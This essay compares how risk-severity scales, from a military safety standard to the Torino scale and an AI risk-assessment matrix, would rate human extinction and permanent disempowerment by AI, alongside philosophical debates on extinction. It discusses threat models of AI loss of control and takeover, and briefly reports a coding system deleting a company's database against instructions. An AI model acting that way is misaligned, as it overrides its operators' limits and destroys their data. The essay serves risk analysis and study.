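Gradual disempowerment doesn't yet have a working definition, even within the narrower field of military systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines it there. The paper repeats three research priorities from Kulveit and colleagues: distinguishing useful AI assistance from the displacement of human influence, finding the tipping points, and measuring whether interventions work. An analyst would need to do at least the first two before choosing a severity category.

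*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative case, a series of lesser disruptions weakens society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, and riots follow. Governments struggling with their own crises can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

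This scenario would count as Catastrophic once people started dying. But five disruptions that each cost $500,000 would appear as five separate Marginal hazards, and nothing in the matrix would show that all five weakened the same society. The severity of the cyberattack also depends on what came before it. A country with spare generators and a trusted government might recover from the same attack in a week, so a single severity score for the attack can't be right for both that country and the weakened one.

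The military definition allows a mishap to be a series of events, and in that respect it handles permanent disempowerment better than some philosophy does. Kasirzadeh points out that Ord uses "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed, yet humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, in which a health crisis in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it isn't much evidence that the collapse would be permanent. The pandemic is also an odd example, since economies recovered from it.

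She also answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She thinks the complexity is a reason to build monitoring systems, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing data on how close each is to a critical threshold. This sounds sensible, but she leaves the threshold values to later work, and without them these bodies wouldn't know when to raise the alarm.

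### Scales for loss of control

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) divides loss of control over AI into three degrees of severity. "Deviation" covers minor harm that people can easily contain, as when a coding system wiped a company's database after being told not to change anything. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

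Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these were Bounded, and the other four were Strict scenarios of human extinction.

The axes of the report's graph are severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing). Adding persistence could improve on the military scale. However, Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic impact as a proxy for both, so every scenario falls on the diagonal and the graph has only one dimension in practice.

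Persistence is also not quite the same as permanence. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway, which leaves the fallen ones down.

They convert dollars to a score with a logarithm:

score = 100 × log(loss in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

A loss of $550 trillion scores 100, and the boundary between Deviation and Bounded, about $1.4 billion, scores 62. The $10 million at which the Catastrophic category begins in the military standard MIL-STD-882E would score 47. A scale like this can separate large losses that the standard groups together. It can't score an outcome that costs nothing, because zero has no logarithm and the lowest point on the scale is $1.

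Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of the report, citing their methodology and the outcome's "uncertain nature." Yet they describe their upper boundary as the point where humanity loses control over its future in an absolute sense, which fits the thirty-year scenario at least as well as it fits extinction. They suggest that later researchers could measure severity by health or wellbeing instead of money. Those measures wouldn't help much here, since the people in the scenario are healthy and might be content.

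Other researchers treat disempowerment as much more central to the subject. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes its concept of loss of control as similar to the condition described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes."

One option is to use more than one scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats existential catastrophe as any of three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, or permanent disempowerment. It describes the state of the world using separate quantities for biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency, which need not share a scale. A disaster that killed half of humanity might leave survivors who could rebuild, while a prosperous population that lost no one might never regain control. A scale based only on deaths would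 rank the disaster as worse and score the permanent loss of control as zero.

Their probability accounting shows what a scale based on deaths and damage omits. Let E be any of the three endpoints and C a civilization-scale catastrophe. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C).

Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second term because it can happen without any collapse. Leaving that term out means assuming that its probability is zero. MIL-STD-882E does roughly this for any loss of control that happens without death, injury or damage.

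Separate endpoints also make the arithmetic harder. Suppose that, after some AI failure, there is a 90 percent chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints. Multiplying gives a 73 percent chance of avoiding them all, which is correct only if the endpoints are independent. The chance would be 90 percent if they always occurred together and 70 percent if no two ever occurred together. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against multiplying the figures without knowing how the endpoints are related.

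An official with a limited budget still has to decide which hazard to fix first, and can't do that using only three quantities with no common scale. But the military standard already combines unlike harms without converting them all to one unit, since a hazard need only meet one of a severity category's criteria to belong in it. Permanent loss of human control could be another criterion, with no need to equate it to a number of deaths, but adding it would require amending the definition of a mishap.

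The new criterion would probably have to be stated in words rather than as a number. Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number from 0 to 1, but they say the number is uncalibrated, and deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a moral judgment. A criterion in words would be vague, but engineers have worked for years with "significant" environmental impact, which is also vague.

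### Whether the loss would be permanent

This matters much less if people would eventually take back control. Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts in *Why do we need social singularity?* that disempowerment would be as smooth as Kulveit and colleagues or Kasirzadeh suggest. In both of their accounts, feedback only makes the danger worse, but Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening and fight it.

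The historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rioters attacked threshing machines. Unions have already gone on strike over AI, and some activists have gone on hunger strike. Jedlička expects these conflicts to grow as one part of society comes to depend on AI for its income while another loses work and autonomy to it.

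Countries also differ in how they adopt AI. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls the technology and public debate about it. Jedlička therefore thinks countries will more likely than not follow different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a "global and permanent" loss.

The argument from differences between countries seems the stronger of the two. In the thirty-year scenario, one large country keeping a civil service that could write its own budget might be enough. Other countries could hire its staff or copy its training, unless the AI-run countries had become powerful enough to stop them. The riots are weaker evidence, because people can resist a change for years and still fail to reverse it. Jedlička acknowledges that the riots' direct impact was often short-lived, and the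 machines stayed.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue, as Jedlička reports, that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. Jedlička doesn't claim to have ruled this out. A failed uprising could strengthen the existing order and permanently fix a society's path. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but the paper warns against survivorship bias, since they might not be as lucky against systems more intelligent than people.

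The meaning of "permanent" is also in doubt. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold," beyond which human expertise could still be rebuilt, but at a cost institutions could no longer justify. If a government had to train 5,000 budget officials at $200,000 each, the bill would be $1 billion, a hundred times the Catastrophic threshold. The standard would not count this as monetary loss, because its definition covers repairs to equipment and facilities, not rebuilding a civil service.

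A high cost also does not make recovery impossible. A government that really wanted its powers back might pay the $1 billion, and the loss would then have been severe but not permanent, and so not existential. The paper also argues that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions can make an institution look responsible and help it justify handing even more over to AI. A signed risk acceptance could plausibly have the same effect.

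Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a claim of permanence needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the harm is severe or prolonged. If people haven't regained control by some date, that doesn't prove they never will. Anyone claiming permanence has to explain why every realistic means of recovery would remain unavailable. This is easy to explain for extinction, because nobody is left to recover, but disempowerment leaves billions of people who might still find a way to regain control.

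Even so, these doubts would not lower the severity category if the standard covered the scenario. Its criteria concern what a mishap *could* result in, so uncertainty about permanence belongs in the probability estimate. An analyst who thought people would probably give in might choose Occasional, making the risk High, while one who found Jedlička convincing might choose Remote, making it Serious. Without frequency data, two analysts who disagreed only about how stubbornly people would resist could send the same hazard to different officials.

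## Whether extinction is more deaths or a different kind of loss

If extinction counts only as 8.2 billion deaths, nine more tenfold categories above Catastrophic would cover it. But that count leaves out everyone who would have been born later and whatever else would end with humanity. If those losses matter, extinction might belong much higher on the same scale, or it might need a separate one.

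### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the bigger difference was between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater."

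Counting deaths supports the majority view that the gap between peace and the first war is larger than the gap between the two wars. The first war would kill 8.118 billion people, and the second would kill everyone, which is only 82 million more, so the first gap is 99 times as large. A severity scale with tenfold steps would put both wars in the same category.

Parfit's reason for disagreeing was the length of the future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole history were a single day, the first 5,000 years would take up less than half a second. Survivors of the first war could rebuild and have the rest of the day. (If they never rebuilt, much of the loss would move into the first gap.)

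Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the lost happiness. Others, who care little about the sum of happiness, would regret the loss of achievements in science and art and of progress toward a just world.

Utilitarians treat extinction as a much larger loss of the same kind. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites estimates ranging from 10<sup>16</sup> future lives if humanity stays on Earth to 10<sup>58</sup> if it spreads through space and runs happy simulated minds. If a life that never happens counts the same as a death, extinction would move from the ninth new severity category to somewhere between the sixteenth and the fifty-eighth. A scale could have that many categories, but extinction's score would depend mostly on guesses about space travel and simulated minds.

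The second group's loss is harder to express as a number of deaths. Nobody has established how many deaths would be as bad as losing all future science, and it's difficult to see how anyone could.

Some philosophers also think humanity itself is valuable. Frick (2020), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the view that humanity has "final value," meaning value for its own sake, and that the right response to this value is to sustain humanity. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that extinction would wrong past people who made sacrifices for later generations.

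Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, thinks the welfare of future people is enough to explain why extinction would be a loss. Fanciullo imagines people being born indefinitely, each with a life just barely not worth living, and expects even those who think humanity has value beyond people's welfare to prefer extinction. Fanciullo then imagines the lives improving one at a time until all are barely worth living, when survival is clearly better. If only welfare matters, survival becomes better than extinction once the good in people's lives outweighs the bad. If humanity has extra value, this happens slightly earlier, while the bad still outweighs the good. Fanciullo finds this implausible and argues that only an arbitrary restriction could avoid it.

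Someone who believes humanity has final value could reasonably want it to continue even if a billion lives were slightly good and a billion and one were slightly bad. But the example shows that extinction may not be the worst outcome. A future in which everyone is miserable seems worse, so a scale that ended at extinction would also stop too low.

### The person-affecting reply

Parfit's utilitarians assume that it is bad if happy people never exist. Person-affecting views deny this because they hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist can't be worse off. Pummer gives two imaginary cases in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*. If we don't create Eve, who would have been happy, she has no complaint because she never exists. But it would clearly be wrong to create Zeke, whose life would contain 60 years of suffering and no happiness.

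Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, defends a careful version of this view against Jeff McMahan, a philosopher who considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. Roberts discusses Jonathan Glover's example in which everyone takes a pill that makes them as happy as possible but infertile. In Roberts's version, the pill raises living people's wellbeing from 8 to 10 but prevents the existence of many future people, who would also have had a wellbeing of 10. Because the pill benefits everyone alive, McMahan reasons that anyone who thinks it makes things worse must be concerned about the people who will never be born.

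Roberts agrees with McMahan that merely possible people matter morally and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. But she thinks a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. Zeke's suffering therefore counts, but Eve's missing happiness doesn't, because Eve never exists in the outcome where it is missing. By the same reasoning, the pill doesn't make the world worse.

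Her neutrality about creating happy people applies only if no other available outcome would be even better for the people created. For example, parents don't have to have a child, but if they do, they should make the child's life better rather than worse.

Roberts shows that McMahan hasn't ruled out her distinction, but not that it is correct. The distinction also has an awkward consequence, because almost any long future would include some lives like Zeke's, and those would count against humanity's survival while the happy lives wouldn't count in its favor.

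Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, which asks whether people could reasonably reject the principles behind an act. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong and accepts two: existing people would suffer pain or death, and extinction would cause psychological trauma. She rejects the other two, the prevention of millions of births and the loss of rational life and civilization. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to her argument and to a similar one by Frick. Both arguments assume that never existing can't harm a merely possible person, who therefore has no claim to be brought into existence.

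If the person-affecting reply succeeds, Parfit's two wars differ only by 82 million deaths and the suffering around them. Those deaths roughly equal the population of Germany, but a death count already includes them.

The dispute matters most if extinction kills nobody. Suppose an accident made everyone on Earth infertile. Humanity would die out in about a century, possibly without any early deaths. Under MIL-STD-882E, infertility might count as a permanent partial disability, which is only Critical. The medical bills for eight billion people would surely pass $10 million and make the accident Catastrophic, but only because of their cost. On a person-affecting view, that rating would leave out little except the distress of the last generation, while on Parfit's view it would leave out nearly all of the loss.

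### When people judge extinction uniquely bad

Parfit was guessing about what most people believe. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 percent. The researchers used 80 percent instead of Parfit's 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater. The researchers counted those who chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent as finding extinction "uniquely bad."

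Other participants saw one of four variations. In the first, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in the second, it sterilized people instead of killing them. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, humanity would have a very long and happy future unless it went extinct, and would recover fully if 80 percent of people died.

| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Supporters of existential risk reduction (71) |
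|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The percentages include only participants who gave the expected ranking, and the sample sizes combine all versions. Members of the last group came from an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups, and all had named existential risk as their most important cause.

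Parfit was right about most people, at least when unprompted. Still, 78 percent of a separate US sample of 183 called extinction bad. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra results fit this explanation in both countries. The sterilization results are less convincing because the increase in the US sample was not statistically significant.

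The reminder raised the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, but it also told them what to consider, so it doesn't show what they would conclude on their own. The happy-future version had the largest effect, so for many people the badness of extinction seems to depend on what the future would have been like. The choice of 80 percent dead also matters. The first gap, between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead, contains only four times as many deaths as the second, between 80 percent and everyone. With Parfit's original 99 percent, it would contain 99 times as many, and presumably even fewer people would have judged extinction uniquely bad.

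The US and Oxford samples were the team's own replications. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) later extended the research to China, though it didn't ask people to compare the two gaps. Of 143 participants in China, 70 percent said extinction within a century would be bad, as did 69 and 66 percent in two US samples. The reasons US participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who would die. These include reasons from both sides of the philosophical dispute.

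Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30 percent in the US and 40 percent in China, far above participants' median estimates of the risk this century, 5 and 15 percent. In another experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered their threshold for prioritizing extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it didn't change how they ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and homelessness. Training in multiplying probability by harm didn't change their priorities either. If people put a number on how bad extinction would be, they don't seem to use it to set priorities.

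### Bostrom's grid

Another approach is to measure severity on two axes. In 2002, Nick Bostrom divided the consequences of a risk into scope (how many people it affects) and intensity (how badly it affects them). He and Milan Ćirković developed this into a grid in 2008. Torres (2015) describes and criticizes the grid in *A New Typology of Risks*. Scope rises from personal through local and global to transgenerational, and intensity rises from imperceptible through endurable to terminal. Existential risks are at the top of both scales.

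The grid can distinguish Parfit's two wars, which have similar death counts. It can also classify a permanent dictatorship as "terminal", because that category includes a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Torres objects that this makes some survivable outcomes terminal, even though the grid treats "endurable" and "terminal" as alternatives. "Imperceptible" and "endurable" also overlap, since anything people barely notice is endurable.

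The scope axis has a more serious problem. Its first three steps measure space, while the fourth adds time. A survivable mutation that one person passes on to every later generation is both personal and transgenerational, so it doesn't fit on the grid. Aging is also hard to place, because it kills everyone but doesn't end the species. Torres therefore splits scope in two and keeps only two kinds of intensity, using "terminal" in its ordinary sense. The table applies that version to several cases, including Parfit's first war.

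| Outcome | Scope in space | Scope in time | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable inherited mutation | Personal | Transgenerational | Endurable |
| Aging | Global | Generational | Terminal |
| War that kills 99%, followed by recovery | Global | Generational | Endurable |
| Permanent, oppressive world dictatorship | Global | Transgenerational | Endurable |
| Human extinction | Global | Transgenerational | Terminal |

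"Endurable" here means only that humanity survives, so the word applies even to a war that kills 99 percent of people, strange as that sounds. The table also cannot show that such a war is worse than one that kills 1 percent. Torres treats endurability as a matter of degree, so an analyst could add finer steps.

The three measures don't produce a single ranking. Extinction is at least as bad as the dictatorship on every measure, but Torres finds it hard to say which is less desirable, since a permanent dictatorship could prevent future lives worth living just as effectively. Torres also uses this point against Parfit, arguing that the difference between peace and the worst survivable outcomes may be as great as the difference between Parfit's two wars.

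### Definitions that misclassify cases

A scale with an existential category needs a definition of what belongs in it. Greaves (2023) examines several definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and finds that the obvious ones are flawed.

Human extinction is both too broad and too narrow as a definition of existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will become uninhabitable, and a very late extinction isn't a catastrophe in any useful sense. Extinction also isn't necessarily a catastrophe if humans evolve into another intelligent species. A better definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, but this still leaves out a nuclear war from which advanced civilization never recovers, or a permanent dictatorship under which most people live badly.

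Greaves then considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. She measures that value as the difference in value between the future and immediate, painless extinction, so the scale doesn't need a natural zero. This definition covers the missing cases but also includes other events. Helping someone across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it led, through a chain of accidents nobody could foresee, to a world dictatorship a century later, a result Greaves finds only "arguably a little strange."

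Another option is to use expected value, which averages over possible futures according to their probabilities. An event then qualifies if

V − V(event) > α × (V − V(extinction)),

where V is the expected value beforehand, the other two terms are the expected values given the event and given immediate, painless extinction, and α is a large fraction, such as 50 or 90 percent.

Suppose the future is worth 100 and extinction 0. A dictatorship takes over, with a 1 percent chance that people will eventually overthrow it and recover the full 100. If life under the dictatorship is worth no more than extinction, the expected value falls to 1. That is a 99 percent loss, which meets the threshold α even if α is set at 90 percent.

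Ord's definition, which is based on humanity's potential, can miss this case. If "potential" means the best future still possible, humanity's potential is still 100 under the dictatorship, because the dictatorship might fall. Greaves thinks potential has to take probabilities into account, which makes the definition equivalent to one based on expected value.

A definition based on expected value can also count events that shouldn't qualify. If people learned years later that a dictatorship was permanent, their estimate of the future's value would collapse, so the discovery itself could count as the catastrophe. Greaves avoids this by considering only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. A brief episode of torture involving enough people could also qualify, even if life then returned to normal. To exclude it, she suggests requiring the loss to be permanent.

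The definition based on actual value seems to fit a severity scale better than the one based on expected value. The probability estimate should already include doubts about permanence, so a severity score that also reflected the dictatorship's 1 percent chance of falling would count that chance twice. The example of the person crossing the road shouldn't be much of a problem for the actual-value definition, because nobody would log such an unpredictable chain of events as a hazard.

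Greaves uses extinction as the benchmark for other losses, and she says this works only if premature extinction is enormously bad. Someone who accepts the person-affecting reply would need a different benchmark.

### Whose values count as potential

Cremer and Kemp object to defining the harm as lost value or potential, because somebody has to decide what is valuable. They think the field's main definitions reflect a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that people should explore becoming posthuman, that more total wellbeing is always better, and that the far future can outweigh the present.

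In 2013, Bostrom included failure to reach "technological maturity" among existential risks. Cremer and Kemp point out that this could put extinction in a nuclear war in the same class as a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress, which most people would probably find odd. Ord leaves the meaning of "potential" more open, for humanity to work out once it is safe, but Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential they haven't defined. They also criticize the definitions for not specifying how large or how certain the loss must be.

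They have a good case against Bostrom's 2013 wording, but a scale based only on deaths also contains the value judgment that people who never exist don't count. The experiments give each side some support. Without prompting, most people didn't find extinction uniquely bad. But the duty to future generations was among the reasons they endorsed most strongly, so concern for the future isn't limited to people who want to become posthuman.

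Cremer and Kemp accept that risk analysis always involves some values. They want researchers to state those values openly and to study the causes of extinction and other catastrophes separately from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. An engineer could then estimate the chance of extinction without deciding whether unborn people matter. The chance of permanent disempowerment is harder to estimate without ethical judgments, because people disagree about which futures would count as a loss.

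### What each position requires of a scale

An ordered list would be enough if it were used only to decide who signs for a risk. It could place extinction above a catastrophe that most people survive without stating how much worse it is. In each version of the experiment, between 78 and 90 percent of the British participants gave the expected ranking, though they disagreed about the gaps between outcomes. Someone who accepts the person-affecting reply might leave out a separate extinction category, since a longer scale of deaths already covers almost everything they think is lost.

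The gaps matter when an official must choose between two safety measures. Suppose one would reduce the chance of a war that kills 99 percent of people by 1 in 1,000, and the other would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. If only deaths count, the first prevents about 8.1 million expected deaths and the second 820,000. If survivors of the war would recover and extinction would also prevent 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the second measure saves about a trillion expected lives and is clearly better. An ordered list can't settle this choice, so a utilitarian who agrees with Parfit needs a numerical measure that includes future lives and has room for futures worse than extinction.

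People who care about humanity's achievements or its final value need at least one criterion besides deaths, because they don't think the loss converts into a number of lives. They don't have to treat extinction as infinitely bad. Extinction could have its own criterion, like the one suggested for permanent loss of control, though the official choosing between the two safety measures would still have to weigh it against deaths.

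## Scales that continue above one death

Several published scales have categories far above a single death. Astronomers made one for asteroids, and researchers have since made others for global catastrophes and for AI. A longer scale helps classify existential outcomes only if its top category doesn't group extinction with much smaller disasters.

### The Torino scale

Astronomers use the Torino scale to tell the public how seriously to take an object that might hit the Earth. According to NASA, the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance of a collision with the damage it would do.

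The damage an asteroid causes depends on its energy. One the size of a basketball court could explode like a one-megaton nuclear bomb, and one a kilometer wide would be tens of thousands of times more explosive, according to The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)*.

Levels 0 to 2 give the public no cause for concern. The other eight form a rough matrix.

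| Damage from an impact | Chance of 1% or more | Serious but uncertain threat | Certain collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 3 | – | 8 |
| Regional | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Global | – | 6 or 7 | 10 |

An impact that would cause extinction rates a 10 on the Torino Scale only if the collision is certain. Level 10 starts at a global climatic catastrophe that "may threaten the future of civilization as we know it" and has no upper limit, so an impact that ruined harvests for two years and killed a billion people would get the same score as one that killed everyone.

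Any certain collision also outranks every uncertain one. Suppose astronomers find one asteroid that will definitely hit and kill 5,000 people, and another with a 10 percent chance of hitting and killing a billion. The first is level 8 and the second is level 6 or 7, although its expected death toll is 20,000 times higher.

Ranking a certain local impact above an uncertain larger one resembles the military matrix's ranking of a worn hoist above extinction, but it is easier to defend. People who live under the local impact need to leave now, while astronomers can keep watching the larger object. Further observations can usually settle whether an asteroid will hit, so most uncertain scores are temporary. NASA expects new observations to move most objects at levels 1 to 4 of the Torino scale down to 0. A few more weeks of tracking can't settle the risk of extinction from a new technology, so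 its score might stay uncertain for decades.

The score does not depend on the time left before impact, but the advice that goes with it does. Worse outcomes score higher, and NASA's descriptions also recommend planning for them earlier. They suggest that governments might plan for an uncertain regional threat if it is less than ten years away, and for an uncertain global one if it is less than thirty years away. At level 7, which can concern an impact at any time in the next century, they recommend international planning.

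### A color scale built around extinction

Turchin and Denkenberger adapted the idea to all large risks in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (2017). Their scale's six colors, from white to purple, mainly represent ranges of the probability that a risk will cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They rate AI red; synthetic biology, nanotechnology and full-scale nuclear war orange; natural pandemics and global warming yellow; and asteroids green.

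They recommend wide ranges, each covering a factor of 100, because nobody can estimate these probabilities precisely and the right response rarely depends on the exact figure. People would need to respond to an asteroid with a 5 percent chance of hitting in nearly the same way as to one with a 25 percent chance.

Extinction fits this scale much better than it fits the Torino scale, because Turchin and Denkenberger rate smaller disasters by their chance of leading to extinction. They assume that any global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least a billion people, has at least a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction. They assume a 1 in 10 chance for a collapse of civilization, because the survivors might lack easily mined fuel and metals, or might be too few to withstand the next natural disaster.

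Under this conversion, a 20 percent chance of a billion-death catastrophe this century would count as a 0.2 percent chance of extinction, which is one color lower than a 20 percent chance of extinction. This treats extinction as 100 times as serious as the catastrophe, although extinction would cause only about eight times as many deaths.

The billion deaths add to the converted score only through the chance that extinction follows, so they count for no more than 82 million deaths would in an extinction. Someone who accepts the person-affecting reply could reasonably object to this. Turchin and Denkenberger say that the collapse of civilization matters in itself, but the conversion factors don't include that.

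The 1 in 100 figure also looks high for at least one of their examples. They cite the climate scientist Luke Oman, who estimated the chance that a severe nuclear winter would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is 100 to 1,000 times lower than their minimum. They could answer that a nuclear war might set off other disasters, which Oman's figure leaves out, but for the minimum to hold, those disasters would have to account for almost all of the risk.

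For many risks, including AI, nobody knows the probability. In a forum post about the paper, Turchin and Denkenberger explain that the color then stands for the amount of prevention the risk requires. This avoids a made-up number, but it is somewhat circular. Experts would choose the color by deciding how much prevention was needed, and officials would then use the color to decide how much to spend on prevention. The colors could still be a convenient way for experts to announce their judgment.

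Turchin and Denkenberger's color-coded scale covers permanent disempowerment less well than extinction. They leave "loss of potential" out of their baseline because they think it is arbitrary and impossible to measure. They list outcomes beyond human extinction, such as the end of all life on Earth or of every civilization within reach, and mention futures of endless suffering but mostly set them aside. A comfortable population that had permanently lost control would get a color only if its situation made extinction more likely.

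### Six levels from a Fibonacci product

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale that an engineer could use more directly. It adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, in which analysts trace how a failure could lead to harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. For each scenario, the analyst chooses one of six harm levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a table converts the pair into a rating from 0 to 9.

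| Harm level | Deaths, from | Dollar loss, from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2: Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3: Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4: Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5: Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6: Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

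Level 1 starts at one death or $10 million, the same threshold as the military standard's Catastrophic category. An outcome at that threshold is therefore Catastrophic on the military scale but "marginal but non-trivial" on this scale, which has five higher levels.

The death thresholds come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. If F(k) is the kth number in the sequence, the upper end of level n is

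F(8) × F(9) × … × F(n + 7).

The eighth Fibonacci number is 21, and the next five are 34, 55, 89, 144 and 233. Multiplying them in turn gives the following limits.

| Harm level | Calculation | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 21 × 34 | 714 |
| 3 | 714 × 55 | 39,270 |
| 4 | 39,270 × 89 | 3,495,030 |
| 5 | 3,495,030 × 144 | 503,284,320 |
| 6 | 503,284,320 × 233 | 117,265,246,560 |

Each rounded result becomes the threshold of the next level. The last result, about 117 billion, is 14 times the number of people alive, so the formula can't produce a usable seventh level. Level 6 therefore includes both extinction and a disaster that kills 500 million people and leaves more than 7.5 billion alive.

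The Fibonacci product is a convenient way to generate steps, but nothing about disasters requires it. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted the levels to grow faster than exponentially because harm from AI can cascade through society, and they chose the starting point to make the thresholds practical. Tenfold steps from one death would need ten levels to reach extinction. The Fibonacci product needs four fewer because its upper levels are very wide.

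Putting extinction on the same level as 500 million deaths is not a serious problem if only deaths count. Extinction kills about 16 times as many people as the smallest level 6 disaster, while the worst level 5 disaster kills over 140 times as many as the mildest. By that measure, the top level is the narrowest of the six. The six-level scale is much better than the military scale.

The scale looks much worse to someone who agrees with Parfit that a war that kills everyone would be far worse than one that kills 99 percent of people. Both wars are level 6, and so is a war that kills 7 percent. Adding another death threshold wouldn't help much. A seventh level would need a different kind of criterion, such as "nobody survives" or "people can never recover."

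The dollar thresholds are less consistent than the death thresholds. Most imply $10 million per death, but at that rate level 4 should start at $400 billion, so the printed $40 billion is probably a misprint. Level 6 should start at $5 quadrillion but is listed at $400 trillion, which may reflect how much wealth there is to lose.

Permanent disempowerment fits at level 6, the top of the scale. One example of harm at that level is a system that improves itself until it can "robustly disempower humanity," and the economic criteria include "near-total value capture by AI." An analyst could therefore place the thirty-year scenario there even if nobody died. But the criteria don't distinguish permanent losses from reversible ones, so a loss of control that people reversed after ten years could also be rated level 6.

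### What the ratings reward

The next table shows how Wisakanto and colleagues combine harm and likelihood. Each row covers a tenfold range of probability, starting from the figure shown.

| Probability, from | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Harm 3 | Harm 4 | Harm 5 | Harm 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
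| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A further row, for probabilities below 1 in a trillion, contains only zeros.

Unlike the military matrix, this table ranks the earlier hazards in the right order. The worn hoist gets a 3, and a 5 in 10 million chance of extinction gets a 6. The generator doesn't reach level 1, because the loss would be only $100,000.

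At first sight, the table seems to favor severity. When the probability falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million, the rating of a level 6 harm drops by three points, from 9 to 6, while the rating of a level 3 harm drops by six.

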